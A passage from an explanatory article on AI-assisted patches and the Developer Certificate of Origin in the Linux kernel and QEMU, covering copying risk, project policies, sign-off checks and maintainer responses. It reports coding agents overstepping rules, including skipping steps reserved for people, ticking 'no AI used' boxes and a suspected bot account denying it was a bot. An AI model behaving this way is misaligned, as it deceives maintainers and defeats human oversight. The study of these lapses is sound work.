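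One proposed exception, in QEMU's *docs/code-provenance*, would have allowed changes with "limited creative content", such as mechanical transformations. This is sensible because such changes leave the model little room to insert anything from elsewhere. If Keller tells an agent to rename a field in two hundred places, her instruction and the existing code determine almost all of the result. But in August 2026 QEMU's policy still listed no exceptions.

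The OpenInfra Foundation, whose projects also use the DCO, accepts AI-generated contributions and asks contributors to label them. QEMU borrowed a sentence from the foundation's policy stating that a sign-off makes the author responsible for the whole patch, including any AI-generated parts. Bonzini would have preferred something lighter but kept the foundation's words rather than write new ones. The two projects still disagree about whether a contributor can responsibly sign off on AI-generated code.

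### Red Hat's reply

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and employs many kernel and QEMU developers, thinks AI assistance and the DCO are compatible. According to its *AI assisted development and open source navigating legal issues*, nobody has ever interpreted the DCO to mean that every line must be the personal creative work of a human developer. Red Hat sees the DCO as mainly about responsibility. The contributor believes they have the right to submit the code, and maintainers can reasonably expect the contributor to have made some effort to check.

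That is a better answer to the objection about ownership than to the one about copying. For copying, Red Hat relies on evidence that it is rare. It argues that the early claims about Copilot that were substantiated typically involved deliberate efforts to get known code out of the tool. It says it has since seen no credible evidence that popular tools systematically reproduce passages long enough to raise copyright concerns.

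The evidence broadly supports this, as long as the stress is on "systematically". Ronacher's test does look like a deliberate effort, because he went looking for a famous function. The test by Xu and colleagues also asked for existing functions but didn't tell the models to copy, and about one result in a hundred was still strikingly similar to existing code. A company that accepts thousands of patches can't assume that none will be that similar.

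Red Hat concedes that "the possibility of occasional replication cannot be ignored". It recommends that developers review AI output as carefully as any other contribution, disclose substantial AI use, and turn on features that flag long matches with open-source code. Only the matching features directly help find copied code. A careful reviewer who can spot a memory leak usually can't tell that a function resembles one in a library they have never seen.

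Red Hat also compares the present worry to cautious companies' earlier fear that open-source projects contained "laundered" code, which contributors had copied from elsewhere and submitted under terms that hid its origin. That fear proved unfounded over time, and Red Hat expects the same with AI. This is a fair point about the kernel, whose source code anyone can search for copies of their own work. The absence of claims is weaker evidence for AI-written code, because much of it is new and SCO took more than a decade to claim some of Torvalds's early code.

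Red Hat acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in AI's success and that projects are entitled to ban AI contributions. Its advice hasn't changed much since. Its November guide, *What should an AI policy actually govern?* (Brooks, 2026), still prioritizes human accountability over banning particular tools.

### A limit on the damage

In May 2026 Bonzini proposed replacing QEMU's ban with a narrower rule. He posted the patch from a Red Hat address, and his explanation, based largely on an email by his fellow developer Kevin Wolf, takes Red Hat's view of the risk seriously. Projects that accept AI-assisted code had not run into serious legal trouble so far, which suggested that the probability of it was not high. But Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, rejected the company's main remedy, writing that in QEMU's view attentiveness and oversight "are not a practical way to address this". He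 added that individual developers don't have a company's lawyers behind them, and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them from QEMU for a long time.

His solution was to allow AI only where copied code would be easy to remove and unlikely to spread. Contributors could use it for tests, documentation, mechanical changes, and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything larger would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Contributors would still sign off the whole patch and add a line such as "AI-used-for: tests" to show what the AI had done.

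This approach assumes that some copied code will eventually get in and tries to keep it easy to remove, so nobody has to know that the code is original. Ellie had likewise warned two weeks earlier that AI-written code in the kernel would be hard to remove once developers had built on it. The kernel has no limit like Bonzini's. Keller's leak fix would qualify under his rule, but her 60-line compression routine would need permission, and an entire driver certainly would.

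Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, agreed with most of the reasoning but saw a flaw in the exception for maintainers. He argued that a maintainer can accept the extra work of reviewing a large AI-written patch on their own behalf, but the legal risk falls on the whole project, so one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive the limit. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might be able to tell that some code is so specific to QEMU, and follows so automatically from its purpose, that accidental copying is almost impossible.

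Bonzini gave the example of QEMU developers, who often write code for a kernel feature that is still under review, then have to adapt it as the kernel's interface changes. An AI could make those later changes, and the code would keep the shape and design that a person gave it. A signer can apply Tsirkin's test too, and it is probably more useful than asking whether code is original in some absolute sense. Keller has good reason to believe that nobody else has written a fix for a particular leak in her own driver, but much less reason to believe the same of a compression routine.

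QEMU's published policy still had the full ban in August 2026, three months after Bonzini's proposal.

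## What must a person do before signing off, and who checks?

A person who signs off AI-written code has to read all of it, understand it well enough to defend it in review, and be satisfied that they have the right to submit it. Nobody checks any of this before the patch arrives. Software can detect a missing sign-off, or one that doesn't match the patch's author, but maintainers rely mainly on asking questions to find out whether the signer understands the code.

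### What the agent does

The agent does most of the work in the Linux kernel documentation's nine-step bug-fixing procedure. Suppose Maria Keller's agent follows it to fix the memory leak in her network-card driver.

The agent starts by reading the process documentation in full. The procedure warns against relying on isolated passages from a keyword search, which seems wise. An agent that searched for "Signed-off-by" could easily find the instructions that require human submitters to add the line and miss the page that forbids agents from adding it.

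Next, the agent notes the commit ID of the code it is examining, so that others can look at the same version. It then searches for bugs and tries to reproduce any that aren't trivial. For the leak, it might make the driver's setup fail a thousand times and measure how much free memory disappears. Maintainers may ignore a report without a reproducer, because many of the unverified reports they receive are wrong.

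If the leak is real, the procedure also requires the agent to write a fix, because an AI assistant that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. It recommends writing the fix in the same session, while the model can still use its earlier reasoning. The agent then runs the reproducer again and discards any fix that fails. The fix must also pass checkpatch and add no compiler warnings.

The agent commits the working fix without a sign-off. But checkpatch also looks for a sign-off, so an agent that runs the script on its finished commit may treat the missing line as another error to correct. The script's manual, also part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists a "--no-signoff" option that turns this check off, but the bug-fixing procedure doesn't mention it.

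Finally, the agent looks up the right maintainers, lists anything it couldn't build or test, and judges whether the leak is a security vulnerability, which people report by a separate route. It leaves the draft fix on Keller's computer for her to review. If she is satisfied with it, she can sign the existing commit with "git commit --amend -s" and email it. If she isn't, she can delete it without having wasted anyone else's time.

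### What the person does

The kernel's guidelines for tool-generated content describe what a person must do before signing off. Dave Hansen, who had asked in 2022 whether any humans looked at the Intel robot's patches, prepared the guidelines with the other members of the kernel's Technical Advisory Board. He didn't think they contained any fundamentally new rules.

The guidelines in the Linux kernel documentation apply when a tool, rather than a person in the sign-off chain, created a meaningful amount of a contribution. They exclude spelling corrections, simple autocompletion, renaming variables and reformatting. They cover commit messages that an AI wrote from the patch or that a tool translated from another language. Contributors who are unsure should assume that the guidelines apply.

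The guidelines mainly require contributors to understand their entire submission, be prepared to answer review comments, and be open about where the content came from. Contributors should not submit anything they can't defend. This goes beyond the DCO, which would let Keller sign a patch she couldn't explain.

The guidelines let her decide how to reach that understanding. For the leak fix, she would need to follow every path through the driver's setup function and make sure each one frees the buffer exactly once, because freeing it twice could be worse than leaking it. She should also test the fix on a real card, particularly if the agent had only a simulation. The licence check would be quick for a fix this small, but for a long, general-purpose routine she would have good reason to also search for similar public code.

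The submitter then has to tell reviewers which tool she used, which parts it produced and how she tested them. If the agent wrote most of the code from a few short prompts, she should include the prompts. For a longer session, a summary is enough. This information belongs in the cover letter and the commit message, even now that the Assisted-by tag is gone.

Maintainers can then treat the patch like any other, ask for more tests, give it lower priority than human-written patches, ask how the model was trained, or reject it. They can also suggest a better prompt, which assumes that the submitter will pass the review on to the tool. After some developers worried that the guidelines wouldn't let maintainers deal firmly with floods of poor patches, Hansen added a final paragraph, based on wording by Lorenzo Stoakes, that lets maintainers reject a series without detailed review if the submitter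 can't defend it.

### The usbio patches

In July 2026, a contributor named He Wei followed much of this advice and still had problems with a patch to usbio, a driver that lets a computer reach other chips through an Intel USB device. He Wei had already fixed one bug in the driver, and the maintainers had accepted that patch, *usb* (2026). He Wei then gave the driver and the fix to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and asked for a variant analysis, a search for similar bugs in the surrounding code, and the model reported three.

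The first was an arithmetic error. Each message to the device starts with a five-byte header, so the driver checks that the data is no larger than the buffer's size minus five. The device reports that size. If a faulty or malicious device reports 1, the driver calculates 1 − 5 using a number type that can't be negative, so on a 64-bit computer the result wraps around to 2^64 − 4. Any message then passes the check, and the driver writes past the end of a one-byte buffer.

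The second bug could make a loop run forever if the reported size was exactly ten. The third made the driver read past the end of a buffer while printing debugging information. Unlike the others, it affected ordinary devices.

Kroah-Hartman asked why the patches had no Assisted-by tag, since He Wei had "obviously" used an LLM. He Wei apologised and said the LLM had found the bugs and written the fixes and commit messages. He Wei had run the build, reviewed the results and decided what to send, and added, "The Signed-off-by line is mine, and I take responsibility for this work."

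A second version followed within the hour, with the tag and a detailed account of who had done what. In the cover letter, He Wei (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/3] usbio*, reported that the memory errors could be reproduced in a small test program that copied the driver's checks. Another program tried every reported size from 0 to 2,048 against every message length up to 4,101, and showed that sizes 0 to 4 defeated the first check. The disclosure was thorough, and included the fact that nobody had run the patches on real hardware.

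The letter also disclosed that Claude had written it, presumably including the lines in which He Wei claims the sign-off and promises to answer review comments.

Kroah-Hartman objected, "Yes, but the LLM did _all_ the work here, that's not good," and added that people can't rely on an LLM being correct. In his experience, only about two thirds of LLM-written patches were proper. In his review of the first patch, *usb* (2026), he complained that it explained an obvious check in a ten-line comment and more than a hundred lines of commit message, and that it tested the sizes by hand although the kernel has a function for this. He also wondered how Git had produced the patch, because part of the usual format was missing.

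He Wei then offered to drop the first two patches and rewrite the third personally. Kroah-Hartman asked why not fix the first two instead, which suggests he thought the bugs were real. Three days later, in the same *usb* thread, Andi Shyti (2026) asked He Wei to check patches before sending them and to write the commit messages without AI, except for help with grammar. Shyti wrote that if he had to read AI-generated messages of this length, he would spend all his time "chatting with AI instead of real people".

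In these replies, nobody disputed He Wei's right to sign. By He Wei's account, a person had read the code, judged it and accepted responsibility, which is what the rule requires. But the sign-off couldn't show how well that person understood the driver. Somebody who knew USB drivers well would probably have replaced the hand-written checks before sending the patch. Kroah-Hartman found these checks by reading the code, which he would have had to do even if the patches had carried no sign-off.

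### What the automatic checks compare

Several programs check sign-offs before a patch reaches Torvalds. Checkpatch looks for the Signed-off-by line and compares its email address with the sender's. In one test result from netdev, the kernel's networking developers, it warned that a contributor's name matched but the email addresses differed. A mismatch is usually harmless, but it may mean that the person who sent the patch isn't the person who signed it.

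Sign-offs are also checked later, in the linux-next test tree. *Missing signoff in the rdma tree* (Brown, 2026) lists commits that lacked a sign-off from the maintainer who had committed them. The check on authors finds commits that lack the author's sign-off, such as the syzbot commit, whose author was a bot.

The sign-off check compares names and addresses but doesn't test whether a name belongs to a person. In another result from netdev, a networking test bot had committed a patch called "syztest" to a tree, and the check failed it because the human author hadn't signed off. The only sign-off it found was the bot's own, under the name "NIPA Bot", and it didn't flag that as a problem.

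The DCO check that many projects use on GitHub works in much the same way. According to the instructions for coding agents in the Linux Foundation's crowd.dev project, the check passes if every commit has a sign-off that matches the author's email address. An agent that uses Keller's Git settings would therefore pass.

No program can determine from a Signed-off-by line who added it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that coding agents most often commit by running ordinary commands on the developer's behalf, and that they don't always disclose their involvement.

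Software could instead try to recognise an agent's commits from their content. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects, after removing every label that named an AI tool. Given one commit by an agent and one by a human, the best detector picked out the agent's about 86% of the time. But only 5.9% of the commits in the test were known to be by agents, so even a small error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. At best, a third of the commits a detector flagged were known to come from agents. The real share may be somewhat higher, because some commits counted as human probably came from agents that left no label.

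The detectors relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. In a typical project, a commit message by Claude Code had 73 words and a human's had 10. Message length is probably less helpful in the kernel, where maintainers expect detailed messages from everyone. Detectors also did badly with agents they hadn't seen in training, and one was barely better than chance at recognising Claude Code. Even a perfect detector would only identify who wrote the commit, not whether Keller had read it before she signed.

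### Do agents add the line anyway?

The best-documented suspected case of a bot contributing to the kernel dates from March 2026. An account under a man's name had sent more than 370 emails, many within a week or two, and already had about 40 commits in the kernel when it submitted a new memory-management module. Stoakes found a matching GitHub account that had asked about connecting Google's Gemini to OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on its own. He concluded that he was probably talking to a bot. The account denied it, writing, "I can promisw you now i am a human, hand on the bible".

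Some maintainers later thought that a real person was writing some of the replies and leaving the patches to an agent. Konstantin Ryabitsev was still asking whether the account was a bot when it applied for a linux.dev email address. Nobody has proved that an agent sent the patches without anyone's involvement, but if one did, it must also have produced their sign-offs. The checks would not have flagged those sign-offs, because the name looked like a person's.

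In a discussion that Stoakes started on social media, Krzysztof Kozlowski asked whether the maintainers should revert all 40 or so commits because they could no longer trust their DCO sign-offs. Stoakes was "pretty fine with that". The commits were mostly trivial, so removing them would have caused little disruption. It would cause far more if other developers had spent two years building on the code.

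Nobody seems to have published a count of how often agents add sign-offs against a project's rules. The nearest evidence is *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), which tested four coding agents on real bugs in 49 open-source projects that had rules on AI contributions, without pointing out the rules. The agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of the 347 runs where it wasn't already in their context.

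Some of these projects reserve a step for a person, such as opening the request to merge the code. In 37 runs on such projects, no agent left that step to a person. When the researchers then told the agents exactly which rule they had broken, only one of the four, which used a DeepSeek model, corrected itself, and it did so in three of nine cases. These figures are very rough because each agent had only nine or ten runs, and the companies have since released newer models. Still, the results cast doubt on Sasha Levin's argument at the 2025 summit that AI tools would comply with the documentation because they follow instructions.

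Yang and colleagues also found that when projects asked contributors to tick a box confirming that they had used no AI, agents sometimes ticked it, which is close to a false sign-off. The agents were much better at following rules that added a task, such as running tests. The kernel's ban on sign-offs requires an agent to leave something out and to stop before sending the patch, and the agents broke this kind of rule most.

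The researchers therefore recommend enforcing such rules outside the agent, for instance by requiring human review. The kernel already has human review, but it happens after someone has signed.

### How maintainers respond

Jonathan Corbet described a newcomer who sent many pages of machine-generated documentation on memory management and never answered reviewers' sharp questions about it. He wrote that in the past, someone who had produced that much would have cared enough to make at least a minimal attempt to defend it. Kernel review has always partly tested whether contributors are serious enough to maintain their code later. Corbet fears that people who submit code they didn't write, and probably don't understand, will not stay to fix it.

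A person can get round this test by pasting each question into an LLM and sending back the answer. Stoakes suggested having a bot look for LLM-written patches and ask their submitters to explain them, because he had found LLMs good at recognising other LLMs' writing. But Horikawa and colleagues found that much simpler statistical methods recognised agents' commits about as well as GPT-6 Sol did. By July, Stoakes expected detection to turn into an arms race.

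Stoakes now expects the kernel to give newcomers no trust until they earn it. "Which sucks," he added, but he considered the issue existential for open source. Jori Koolstra wanted maintainers to be free to ignore what they see as careless AI output without having to justify it. In an exchange Stoakes quoted, Koolstra said the kernel's mentorship programme already does this, because small clean-up patches are mainly a way to get people interested in the kernel, and an LLM could write them anyway.

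Kroah-Hartman adopted a stricter rule for drivers/staging, which holds drivers that aren't yet up to the kernel's standard and which he uses to train newcomers. In early August 2026, about a week after the usbio exchange, he announced that he would no longer accept LLM-written or LLM-assisted patches there, except for security fixes that the submitter has tested on the actual hardware. The usbio patches would not have qualified for this exception if they had been for staging.

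He uses AI himself. When he sent out fixes for bugs found with an AI-assisted tool, he told reviewers not to trust them at all and to make sure he wasn't "just making this all up", according to It's FOSS's *Is a Clanker Being Used to Carry Out AI Fuzzing*. Although he is one of the kernel's most senior developers, he did not consider his own sign-off a substitute for review.

Other projects use "responsibility" in much the same practical sense. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects and found that 43.4% make contributors responsible for what they submit, while none of the others expressly releases them from that responsibility. According to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), accountability in such policies means that contributors have to explain, revise and stand behind their code during review, not that they take the blame. The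 cloud-software project CloudNativePG tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer.

### What the signer answers for in law

The kernel's page asks the signer to take "full responsibility for the contribution", but the DCO doesn't make the signer fully liable in law. The signer doesn't promise that the code works, or agree to pay if it causes damage. *DCO and AI Attribution for AI-Assisted Commits*, a set of instructions for coding agents adapted from the kernel's page, expands the phrase to "full legal and ethical responsibility", which the DCO doesn't support.

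If Keller's leak fix crashes a company's servers, her certificate is still true. The GPL also excludes any warranty and most liability for damages, as far as the law allows. But she would have to answer to the maintainers, who would expect her to help repair the driver.

Copied code is a greater legal risk. If Keller publishes somebody's compression routine without permission, the owner can sue her with or without a sign-off, even if she believed her agent had written something new. If she knew about the copying, a sign-off could make things worse for her, because it would show that she had lied.

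The owner could sue others besides her. Her employer may be liable if she wrote the patch as part of her job. The maintainers who accepted it, Torvalds, and every company that sells a device with that kernel in it have also copied and distributed the routine. A rights holder who wants money is more likely to pursue those companies, as SCO did, than an individual developer. The owner could also sue the company that made the AI model, since the court in Munich held OpenAI responsible for song lyrics in ChatGPT's answers.

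The owner of the copied code keeps all of these options, because they never agreed to the kernel's documentation. The four duties only determine whom the project holds responsible. A device maker that had to pay damages over the routine might try to recover the money from Keller. Because the DCO contains no indemnity, the company would need some other legal ground, such as evidence that she knowingly made a false statement and that the company relied on it.
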